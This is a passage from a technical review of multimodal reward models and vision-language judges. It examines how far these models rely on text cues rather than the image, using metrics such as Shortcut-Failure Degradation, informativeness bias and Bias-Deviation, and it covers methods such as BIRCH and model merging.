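2. Take a test set from another dataset and separate the pairs that the text-only model ranks correctly from those that it ranks wrongly.
3. Measure the standard model's accuracy on each group, with the images. SFD is its accuracy on the pairs that the text-only model gets right, minus its accuracy on the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong.

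SFD would be 100 points if the standard model ranked every pair exactly as the text-only model does, and zero if the two models' errors were unrelated. Across the six combinations of training set and foreign test set, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

To get a sense of the scale, let $p$ be the text-only model's accuracy on the test set and $A$ the standard model's. The standard model's accuracy on the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong is then

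$$A_{\text{fail}} = A - p \cdot \text{SFD}$$

If the text-only model were right on 60% of pairs in a hypothetical test set, and the standard model matched its averages from the experiment (68.1% accuracy overall, with a 39.5-point gap between pairs the text-only model gets right and pairs it gets wrong), the standard model would score about 84% on the pairs the text-only model gets right and $68.1 - 0.6 \times 39.5$, or about 44%, on the rest. It would therefore do slightly worse than a coin toss when the text cues failed, even though it receives the image as input.

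The largest reported gap, 57.5 points, leads to a similar conclusion without any assumption about $p$. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the standard model ranked at most 42.5% of the text-only model's failures correctly.

SFD connects the text cues to the poor results on other datasets more strongly than the removal experiment does. On those datasets, the standard model still tends to make the same mistakes as a text-only model, even though it has the image and the old cues no longer work well.

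### Could those pairs simply be harder, or mislabelled?

Two models can fail on the same pairs without sharing a shortcut. Suppose half the pairs in a test set are easy, and both models rank them correctly 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and both models guess. Within each half, the models' errors are independent. The standard model is then right on 76% of the pairs that the text-only model gets right and on 57% of those it gets wrong. This gives an SFD of 19 points, entirely because some pairs are harder than others.

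However, difficulty can only explain accuracy down to 50%, because a model that finds a pair too hard will guess and be right half the time. An accuracy of 42.5% or less means that the standard model was misled in the same direction as the text-only one or that the labels are wrong, unless the text-only model failed on so few pairs that the result is due to chance.

Wrong labels can produce a positive SFD even for a perfect reward model, one that always ranks the truly better answer first. Suppose a text-only model ranks that answer first 70% of the time and 13% of the labels are random errors. The perfect model then appears to be right on 94% of the text-only model's successes and 74% of its failures, which gives an SFD of 20 points. If the text-only model were right 85% of the time, SFD would be 43 points, but this case is probably uncommon, because Li, Wen and colleagues found that text-only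 models did badly on foreign datasets.

The 13% figure is roughly the highest rate of random label errors consistent with the in-distribution results, because no model can predict such errors and the standard models reached 87% on both VLFeedback and RLHF-V. On POVID they reached 100%, so its labels can contain almost no random errors. Label errors could therefore explain a good part of the average SFD, though probably not all of it. A perfect model would have scored at least 87% on these tests, while the real ones averaged 68.1% on foreign data.

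Systematic label errors are harder to exclude. If GPT-4V consistently rated a certain style too highly, a model could learn that preference from the text, and high in-distribution accuracy would not reveal the problem. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) raises this concern about VLFeedback and similar datasets, because the rating model had no reference answer and may not have known the correct one. Adding unfiltered pairs from five public datasets, including VLFeedback and POVID, to the paper's own training data lowered its reward model's accuracy over three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%. Correcting and filtering the added pairs raised accuracy to 80.5%.

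That comparison suggests a problem with the public data, but it doesn't show how many VLFeedback or POVID labels are wrong. It used all five datasets together, and Zhang and colleagues chose which labels to change partly by whether reward models agreed with those labels. The unfiltered data also raised accuracy on the smallest of the three benchmarks, from 84.7% to 92.9%.

Li, Wen and colleagues raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% on the same tests, without new data, by retraining with a method that gives more weight to training pairs that cannot be judged from the text alone. This gain is the best evidence that at least some of the missed pairs were neither too hard nor mislabelled.

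SFD would be much easier to interpret with a control that separates the test pairs by the errors of a second standard model, trained with a different random seed, instead of the text-only model's errors. Li, Wen and colleagues don't report this control. If the gap were still about 40 points, SFD would mostly reflect what any two similar models have in common, whereas a much smaller gap would make the text cues the likelier cause.

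### Length and inserted details

Length is an obvious text cue that the models could be using, because the longer answer usually wins in RLHF-V and VLFeedback and usually loses in POVID. If the test sets have the same proportions as the training data and no pairs tie in length, a model that learned from POVID to prefer the shorter answer would be right on about 68% of POVID pairs, 40% of VLFeedback pairs and 32% of RLHF-V pairs.

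The results fit this rule only partly. The POVID model does worst on RLHF-V, as the rule predicts, but its accuracy there is 47.8%, not the predicted 32%. The rule fails badly for the RLHF-V model. A model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer longer answers would be right on about 31% of POVID pairs, but the actual model was right on 75%, so it must have learned something else that carries over to POVID.

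Balancing the test sets by length had only a small effect, which supports the same conclusion. On POVID, the text-only model reached 99.5%, and length can account for at most about 68 percentage points of that.

POVID's inserted hallucinations often add description that the prompt didn't request, and much of the rest may come from this cue. Li, Wen and colleagues give only one example of it. Measuring how much a model depends on it would require many pairs that separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of the edit.

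Li, Fan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own reward models, which they trained to score captions above altered copies of the same captions. Every scorer they tried ranked an original caption above a copy with one false edit at least 93% of the time. When the edits kept the caption true, their 2-billion-parameter model scored the original higher only 51% of the time, so it wasn't just penalising edited text. A simpler scorer, which rates a caption by the probability the underlying vision-language model assigns to it, still scored the original higher 91% of the time. The simpler scorer's success on the false edits is therefore weak evidence that it detects errors.

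The 8-billion-parameter model preferred the original to a true edit only 29% of the time. Running the same comparison on a model trained on POVID would show whether that model reacts to hallucinations or to the extra description.

### More data, sharper images, larger models

The reward model trained on VLFeedback generalised best, but VLFeedback is also by far the largest dataset. Li, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on random subsets of it to check whether size was the reason.

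| VLFeedback training questions | Accuracy on VLFeedback | Average on POVID and RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 5,000 | 86.4% | 78.4% |
| 79,000 | 87.1% | 79.3% |

Training on about 26 times as much data raised the out-of-distribution score by half a point. After the first few thousand questions, adding more of the same kind hardly helps.

Each VLFeedback question has four answers and can supply up to six pairs, so the subset of 3,000 questions could contain up to 18,000 pairs, about as many as POVID. Size is therefore unlikely to explain why POVID does so much worse. RLHF-V has only 5,265 pairs, so size could still partly explain its disadvantage.

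The averages also cover different tests, since each model's average leaves out its own training dataset. POVID is the easiest test for models trained on other datasets, and only the POVID model's average excludes it. The ranking is the same when models are compared on the same test. On RLHF-V, the VLFeedback model scores 69.0% and the POVID model 47.8%. On POVID, the VLFeedback model scores 89.5% and the RLHF-V model 75.0%. On VLFeedback, the RLHF-V model scores 67.5% and the POVID model 60.0%.

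Larger models, like sharper images, helped only somewhat. Li, Wen and colleagues repeated the tests with the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2. Overall accuracy rose with size, but all three sizes did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. We should expect roughly this if the easy cues in the training pairs are the main problem, because more data, sharper images and larger models don't remove them.

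### Newer base models

InternVL2 is from 2024, and later vision-language models read images much better. Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of the diagnosis on these newer models, but neither includes the image-removal test in its main experiments.

Zhang and colleagues, whose default base model is Qwen3-VL-8B, found a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, a dataset in which people ranked answers from a fixed set of models. Its accuracy was 94.7% on a 170-pair benchmark built by the dataset's creators, but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. A reward model trained on 50,000 of Zhang and colleagues' own pairs scored 77.1% and 75.9% on the same benchmarks.

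They attribute the gap to style. In MM-RLHF the preferred answers often come from the stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognise how those models write. In their own data, the same model usually writes all the candidates for a question. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the use of reference answers during labelling, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from matching the style. They also say that reward models trained on inserted errors learn the pattern of the edits, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it separately.

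Li, Fan and colleagues show more directly that near-perfect in-distribution accuracy can fail to transfer to other data. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to prefer an image's own caption to the caption of another image. The model reached 99% accuracy on such pairs but only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%. They attribute the poor transfer to length and style.

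Length preferences also depend on the base model. Li, Fan and colleagues used the same method to make training pairs for two reward models, but the one built on the 2-billion-parameter version tended to favor shorter answers and the one built on the 8-billion-parameter version tended to favor longer ones. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, where length largely decides the outcome, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%. That gap put the smaller model ahead on the whole benchmark, by 70.8% to 65.9%, although the larger model led by 65.8% to 60.2% in the categories the researchers consider informative. How often the longer answer wins in the training data is therefore not enough to predict whether a reward model will favor long or short answers.

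Other preference datasets may be harder to judge from the text alone than the three that Li, Wen and colleagues chose. Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset labelled by open models, and it reached only 63.7% accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. This doesn't prove that RLAIF-V has weaker text cues, because the model is smaller than InternVL2-8B and was trained differently. But it is a reason not to assume that removing the image would lower accuracy by about three points on every dataset.

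## Do vision-language models prompted as judges look at the image?

Judge models use the image to some extent, but they often follow the wording when it conflicts with the image. How often this happens varies greatly between models, and two tests can give opposite impressions of the same model.

Whether judges look at the image matters for scalar reward models because judges supply much of their training data, as GPT-4V did for VLFeedback. If a judge favours a fuller description over an accurate one, a reward model trained on its labels will probably learn the same preference, and it will still look accurate when tested on more labels from that judge. Developers also use judges directly to filter data, choose outputs and provide rewards (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026, *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*). *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of judges for assistance to visually impaired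 people, advises against using current judges for evaluation or rewards where safety is at stake without examining them first.

### Accuracy with and without the image

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better, once with the image and once without it. Their Image Reliance Score (IRS) is the judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. They used human preferences from VL-RewardBench and MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 pairs of answers from six models.

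| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With image | IRS | VL-RewardBench, without image | With image | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 66.5% | 0.99 | 57.9% | 61.1% | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | 66.9% | 1.98 | 53.7% | 56.3% | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.82 | 55.4% | 59.5% | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.3% | 56.2% | 2.89 | 42.6% | 44.8% | 2.13 |
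| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.0% | 59.0% | −1.01 | 46.3% | 48.8% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.5% | 65.4% | −0.13 | 54.1% | 56.0% | 1.88 |

The gains are small everywhere, and two judges did slightly worse on MLLM-as-a-Judge when they had the image.

The net gain can be small even when many choices change, as in the removal test on trained reward models. Removing the image could have reversed between 1% and 68% of GPT-4o's choices on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

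Most of the familiar pairs in Li, Wen and colleagues' tests could be judged from the wording alone, but that explanation works less well here. GPT-4o was right on only 65% of pairs without the image, so seeing it could have raised accuracy a lot, even if some of the labels it missed are matters of taste.

Still, wording can reveal more than a benchmark's builders intend. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited a set of preferences between descriptions of emotion in videos. A classifier that used only word counts identified which model had written a description 99.5% of the time. Some models won far more comparisons than others, so identifying the model made the preference much easier to predict. MLLM-as-a-Judge also compares answers from different models and could contain a similar cue.

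### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues think informativeness distracts the judges, meaning the explanations, facts or examples an answer adds to a minimal reply. In one of their examples, the question is what a park is called, and the photograph doesn't show the name. One answer says so. The other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name could not be determined.

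To measure this, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone. Human annotators agreed with its picks on 91% and 94% of samples from the two benchmarks. The researchers then split the pairs by whether people preferred the more or the less informative answer. Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy on the rest. Like Shortcut-Failure Degradation, it compares pairs where a text cue works with pairs where it fails, but here the researchers chose the cue in advance.

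On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o judged 85.3% of pairs in the first group correctly and 26.3% in the second, a bias of 59.0 points. The bias was 52.9 points for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. Pairs in the second group may well be harder, since they often depend on a visual detail. But 26.3% is far below chance, so GPT-4o systematically chose the wrong answer.

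The more informative answer was the better one in 68% of the pairs, so a rule that always picked it would be right slightly more often than GPT-4o was with the image. Given the two accuracies, GPT-4o must have chosen the more informative answer in about 82% of all pairs. When Zou and colleagues resampled the benchmark so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

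The image has some influence on the judges. IRS was higher for every judge, on both benchmarks, on the pairs where informativeness misleads. Removing the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. So the judges used the image more on the pairs where they needed it most, but not enough to overcome their preference for detail.

More informative answers are usually longer, so the bias could be a preference for length. To check, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Length explains some of the bias but probably not most of it. The test is imperfect because padding makes an answer repetitive, and a judge might reasonably mark that down.

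The researchers also found many errors in the human preference labels and corrected them by hand before testing. This probably made the labels more accurate, but the scores aren't comparable with other published results on these benchmarks, and the choice of which labels to correct could have affected the measured bias.

### Misreading the image, or reading it and ignoring it

Zou and colleagues give examples to support their claim that judges can often work out the right answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct answers and changed a visual claim, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning fluent. They also asked each judge directly about that visual fact.

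Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% it also got the direct question wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly and still ranked the answers wrongly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, the two shares were 9.4% and 14.1%. A model can sometimes guess the direct question correctly, so the second share is probably somewhat too high. But if it is even roughly right, reading the image more accurately would fix only about half of these errors.

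Baseline judges' accuracy was above 80% when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, but fell by more than 10 points when only the visual claim was wrong. A judge's success at rejecting bad answers can therefore depend on errors that are detectable from the text alone.

### BIRCH: correct the answers, then compare

If judges can often read the image but don't apply what they read, a different procedure might help without any training. Zou and colleagues propose one called BIRCH:

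1. The judge checks each answer against the image and rewrites what is wrong or unsupported. If an answer calls an aircraft a "Boeing 747" and the model can't be identified, the correction is "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model is unclear.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor, which keeps every valid detail from both.
3. It compares the two original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

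The first two steps take place in a single generation, so BIRCH needs one more call than ordinary judging.

The reference answer has to be as detailed as the answers being judged. When GPT-4o wrote its own answer and used it as the reference, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points in cases where informativeness misleads but fell by 4.6 points where it helps, because it rejected true details that the reference omitted. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. With BIRCH, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% where informativeness misleads and from 85.3% to 90.1% where it helps.

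Overall, GPT-4o improved from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. Across eight judges and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points. Models with stronger vision generally gained more, which makes sense because a judge has to detect an error to correct it. In one failure, the anchor kept an incorrect figure of "5.2 million" instead of changing it to 5,200 million.

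BIRCH reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. GPT-4o still gets more than half of the misleading pairs wrong, and its remaining bias is 44.8 points. The extra call also raised the average time per pair from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100 GPU. Choosing among 16 candidates by knockout takes 15 comparisons, so at these speeds it would take about 112 seconds instead of 58 if every comparison needed a new anchor.

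### Replacing the image with a black or unrelated one

A second approach leaves out human preferences and checks whether a judge lowers its score when the evidence for an answer disappears. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, built a benchmark of 1,804 samples from 29 sources and tested 26 models on it. The judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10, first with the correct inputs and then with one of them changed. If $y$ is the first score and $\hat{y}$ the second, Bias-Deviation (BD) is

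$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\right]$$

averaged over the samples with $y > 1$. It measures how much of the possible drop actually occurs. An answer that goes from 9 to 3 contributes 6/8, or 0.75. Higher is better here, because an answer about a picture deserves less credit when the picture is missing or wrong.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
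|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.989 |
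| Average over all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

In the last column, which serves as a control, every judge in the table cut its score almost to the minimum when the answer didn't fit the question, so none of them avoids low scores in general. GPT-5.1 did this every time the question was unrelated, but when the image was unrelated, it lowered its score by less than a third of the possible amount.

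General ability doesn't predict these results well. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored below the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic, a model trained to evaluate answers, scored 0.238, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.452. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training recipe matters more.

Prompts help a little. Telling judges to inspect each input separately before scoring raised the average over the benchmark's nine tests from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini. For comparisons of answers, *MJ1* (2026) similarly reports that a prompt imposing a fixed sequence of verification steps added 1.7 points on the multimodal reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Across that whole benchmark, frontier judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are right on 70–76% of comparisons.

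### What a drop in score means for selection

BD can mislead in both directions about how well a judge chooses between answers. In the street-crossing example, a judge might give "The light is red" a 9 and "The light is green" an 8 for any photograph of a crossing, and a 2 and a 1 when the image is black. Its BD would be 0.94, better than Gemini 3 Pro's, yet it would always pick "red". Blacking out the image lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't change which answer wins.

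Now suppose another judge gives 9 to the colour that the photograph shows and 2 to the other, so it chooses correctly every time. When the image is black, it gives both answers a 9 because neither can be ruled out. The correct answers still score 9 and the wrong ones rise from 2 to 9, so BD is zero.

The second judge is plausible because a black image is an unusual input. A model may treat it as a failed upload and score the answer as if it described a picture that didn't arrive. When Lee and colleagues let three judges abstain, the judges did so on 6.5% to 26.1% of samples, and the general pattern stayed the same among the rest. Low BD on unrelated images is harder to justify, since the judge does receive a picture and the answer contradicts it. But a judge can pass that test by checking only whether the answer roughly fits the picture's topic, and candidates for one question nearly always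 share a topic.

Small BD values also include noise, because the formula counts drops in score and ignores rises. If a judge gives an answer 8 with the image and randomly gives it 7 or 9 without the image, its average score doesn't change but its BD is 0.07. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's BD of 0.082 for black images is only slightly higher.

### Ranking and scoring

Best-of-N needs only the order of the candidates, so a judge with unreliable scores might still select well. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*. They compared three judges' scores with human ratings from 1 to 5 on 5,717 answers covering 14 kinds of visual task. They then used a calibration set to turn each score into an interval intended to contain the human rating 90% of the time.

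LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores correlated with human ratings more strongly on chart questions than on any other task (0.507), but the intervals for chart questions averaged 3.08 points wide on a scale that spans 4. The scores therefore gave a fair indication of which answers were better but very little information about how good any one answer was. Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing answers in pairs when the intervals are this wide.

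The claim that the judges "can rank" needs some qualification. Over all tasks, the three judges' correlations were only 0.30 to 0.46, and they were calculated across answers to different questions. A judge could therefore get a positive correlation by giving lower scores on harder-looking questions, even if it scored all candidates for the same question equally. The study also didn't remove or change any images, so the judges' ranking ability could come partly from the text.

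Noisy human ratings explain part of the poor scoring. On a captioning benchmark where several annotators rated each caption, the same judge reached a correlation of 0.906 and its intervals shrank to 0.68 points.

### Newer judges and more precise tests

Newer models have followed those in MM-JudgeBias, and researchers have tested several of them as judges, though on different tasks. The results are mixed.

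Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 judges whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was figurative or literal in a given sentence, and told them to ignore the accompanying image. Adding an image that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite reading changed 19.4%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed fewer, 9% to 12%. When the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the changes went towards the meaning shown. Labelling sentences is quite different from comparing answers about a picture, but the results show that a verdict can depend on whether there is an image without following what the image shows. This weakens any test that only removes the image.

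Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, used pictures from a simple grid-world simulator. They paired each successful sequence of moves with a failure, made by changing the world and replaying the same actions. Gemini 3 Flash told success from failure in 67% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% of the successful sequences, and its verdicts were perfectly consistent between two ways of presenting the images because it rejected nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 6% or 12%, depending on the presentation. These results are weak evidence of how the same models would compare ordinary answers, because judging moves on a grid is an unusual task and the reported percentages are consistent with only about 18 sequences per judge.

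Khanbayov and Kurban come closer to the ideal test, in which the correct verdict reverses with the image. They take a piece of reasoning with one false visual claim, edit the image so that the claim becomes true, and check whether the verdict changes. Their score is the rate at which verdicts change after the edit, minus the rate at which they change when the image is only re-encoded. It is 0 for a judge that ignores the image and 1 for one that always follows the edit.

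A judge that rarely changes its verdict after an edit may be ignoring images, or it may have failed to notice that particular edit. The paper therefore also measures how often the judge, given the original image, scores the correct reasoning above the version with the false claim. If the two texts are equally plausible without the image, a judge that ignores it can't exceed 50%. Llama 3.2 Vision shows why both measurements are needed. On 22 science questions, it never changed its verdict after an edit, but it scored the correct reasoning higher every time when given the original image.

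Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best averages over four datasets, scoring 0.70 for following edits and 87% for detecting false claims. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and 65%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20 and 50%. On the two larger datasets, Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. This estimate assumes that the edited detail is the only part of the image that affects the judge's verdict.

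They also criticise tests with blank images, including IRS, for not separating the effect of a missing image from the effect of its content. Their four proprietary judges changed 77% of verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was the wrong one. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also appear in MM-JudgeBias, where both reacted more strongly to the wrong image (0.760 and 0.905) than to a black one (0.423 and 0.556). The studies used different materials, and MM-JudgeBias measures the size of a drop instead of counting changed verdicts, but their disagreement is still a good reason not to rank judges by a single test of this kind.

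Neither of Khanbayov and Kurban's measures predicted how well a judge selects. When judges chose among several candidate answers about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong one 11% of the time, the lowest rate reported, even though its average for following edits was weak. VisualPRM-8B, a reward model trained to score reasoning steps, had the second-highest average for following edits, 0.57, but picked a visually wrong answer 42% of the time. Llama 3.2 Vision did so 71% of the time. With so few judges, the study could easily have missed a real relationship, but for now the safest way to learn how well a judge selects is to test it on selection.

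## When is judging by the text alone good enough?

Judging by the text alone is good enough when the candidates differ in ways that can be seen without the image, such as a calculation error or an ignored instruction, but it fails when they differ in what they claim about the image. Preference data without images is useful in more cases than text-only judging, because a reward model can learn from text what makes an answer good and still use the image when it scores.

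### What the answer itself reveals

A scorer without the image can check whether the steps of an argument follow from each other and whether the answer is clear, inoffensive and in the requested format. Wang, Wang and colleagues give an example in which two answers reach the same area for a sector of a circle, but the better one derives it correctly while the worse one rambles. Looking at the figure would add little here, because the results agree.

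Many answers combine a reading of the image with reasoning about it: "The chart shows 40 in 2019 and 60 in 2020, so sales rose by 50%." A text-only scorer can check the arithmetic but not the two readings. Suppose an answer is correct only if both parts are, the reading is right with probability $a$, and the reasoning is right with probability $b$, independently. A scorer that recognises valid reasoning perfectly and never uses the image then reaches a best-of-N accuracy of

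$$A_N = a\,\big(1-(1-b)^N\big)$$

which can't exceed $a$. Take two invented vision-language models that both start at 47.5%. The first reads well and reasons badly, with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.5$, and text-only selection raises it to 89% at N = 4. The second reads badly and reasons well, with the two values exchanged, and the same selection raises it only to 50%. How useful text-only judging is therefore depends on the kind of mistake the candidates usually contain. (In practice the two parts are unlikely to be fully independent, since a misread number can lead to an absurd conclusion that a text-only scorer would notice.)

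### What text preferences teach

The usual argument for text data is that there is more of it. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues had about 83,000 image pairs, from what they believed was the largest open dataset, and over 340,000 text pairs from UltraFeedback alone. This argument has since weakened. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one image dataset with 2 million pairs, more than all their text datasets combined.

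They also trained a separate reward model on each of eleven datasets and kept seven of the datasets. They dropped three that helped little, along with the full UltraFeedback set, which did well but closely resembled a smaller selection of its clearest pairs. Their default base model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so even a reward model trained only on text pairs could process images.

| Training data | Images | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination part | Multimodal RewardBench |
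|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Yes | 83,000 | 73.2% | 92.4% | 65.3% |
| MMPR v1.2 | Yes | 2,000,000 | 78.7% | 95.5% | 69.8% |
| R1-Reward | Yes | 200,000 | 75.6% | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Tulu 3 | No | 65,000 | 55.1% | 60.4% | 70.1% |
| OLMo 2 | No | 378,000 | 59.8% | 57.6% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs | No | 63,000 | 56.1% | 62.6% | 68.4% |
| Mixed text sources | No | 63,000 | 65.6% | 61.6% | 71.4% |

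On Multimodal RewardBench, three of the four text-only training datasets beat every image dataset, though the R1-Reward figure is uncertain because the paper also gives 67.9% for the same data. On VL-RewardBench, all the image datasets did better, and the gap is largest for hallucination.

As a rough baseline, an untrained model prompted to choose between two answers scored 64.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, 44.2% on the general part of VL-RewardBench and 58.3% on the hallucination part. Compared with this baseline, text training improved general judgement by 13 to 31 points but changed hallucination detection by only −0.7 to +4.3 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the untrained model gave its choice in words rather than as a score.

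Zhang, Yang and colleagues credit the safety and mathematics content of the text data. Their breakdown only partly supports this, because image datasets produced the highest scores in both categories (97.7% for safety and 79.0% for mathematics). The four text datasets also did better than RLAIF-V and MMPR on general preferences, scoring 57–66% compared with about 50%.

RoVRM combines both kinds of data, starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B:

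1. The reward model first trains on text pairs.
2. It then trains on pairs about images, with a written caption in place of each image.
3. Finally it trains on image pairs.

For the first two phases, Wang, Gan and colleagues selected 20,000 text pairs and 10,000 caption pairs. They estimated how each pair would change the model's weights and kept those whose effect was closest to that of the next phase's data. The table below gives best-of-8 results for candidates from LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-Bench tests general helpfulness, graded by GPT-4, and AMBER measures hallucination.

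| Selector | LLaVA-Bench score | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.7 | 37.1% |
| Reward model trained on image pairs only | 73.6 | 29.0% |
| RoVRM | 82.0 | 23.9% |
| RoVRM without the text phase | 71.3 | 26.7% |
| RoVRM without the caption phase | 78.0 | 24.9% |

Without the text phase, RoVRM kept 79% of its reduction in hallucination but only 30% of its gain on LLaVA-Bench. As in the BaseReward results, the reward model seems to learn mostly general quality from text pairs, while its ability to catch false claims about an image comes mostly from other sources. GPT-4 may favor detailed answers, as other judges do, so the LLaVA-Bench gain could be partly stylistic.

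Text training also reduced the need for image pairs. RoVRM performed about as well with 5,000 image pairs as the reward model trained on all 83,000 and no text. Results were worse with no image pairs, although Wang, Gan and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on text was still usable.

### Learned from text, scored with the image

Even when text data works well for training a reward model, the model may still need the image at scoring time. It learns its preferences from the training data, but it can only check an answer against the input it receives. A model that has learned from text to mark down answers that contradict the prompt could also mark down answers that contradict an image, provided it receives the image.

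Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, come closest to separating the two. They combined Llama-3.2-11B-Vision with a text reward model, without further training. Both descend from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their weights correspond. If $\theta_0$ denotes the ancestor's weights, the simplest version that uses them is

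$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{vision}} - \theta_0) + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{reward}} - \theta_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of each model's changes to keep. The merged model takes its visual encoder from the vision-language model and its scoring layer from the reward model. Li, Lin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using 400 image pairs.

They then ran best-of-8 on candidates from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, using TextVQA, which has questions about writing in photographs, and MMMU-Pro, which has college-level problems. In the "vision" version of MMMU-Pro, the question appears only inside the image.

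| Selector | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, standard | MMMU-Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 48.2% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| Text reward model Tulu 2.5 | 42.6% | 29.8% | 21.4% |
| Text reward model Tulu 3 | 27.4% | 29.4% | 20.4% |
| Tulu 2.5 with a written description of the image | 43.2% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| Merged model (Tulu 2.5), with image | 59.0% | 31.0% | 22.7% |
| Same merged model, without image | 38.7% | 31.8% | 21.0% |

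On TextVQA, both text reward models, which judged real candidates without seeing the image, did worse than a random choice, Tulu 3 by almost 21 points. The prompt asked for a single word or phrase, so the answers contained no reasoning to judge, and whatever wording the reward models preferred was more common among wrong answers.

The merged model reached 59.0% with the image and 38.7% without it. Its weights were the same both times, so the difference comes from the input. Part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar text-only input, but the original text reward models, which are built for such input, also scored below chance.

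The strongest evidence for judging by text alone comes from MMMU-Pro. On the vision version, the two text reward models received neither the image nor the question and still beat a random choice by 2 to 3 points. The candidates included written reasoning, and its quality apparently helped the models choose. On the standard version, all five merging methods that Li, Lin and colleagues tried with Tulu 2.5 did slightly better without the image, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. They suggest that coherent reasoning matters more there than visual understanding. However, the best of these selectors reached only 32.1%, 3 points above random, and gains this small don't show whether a better selector would benefit from the image.

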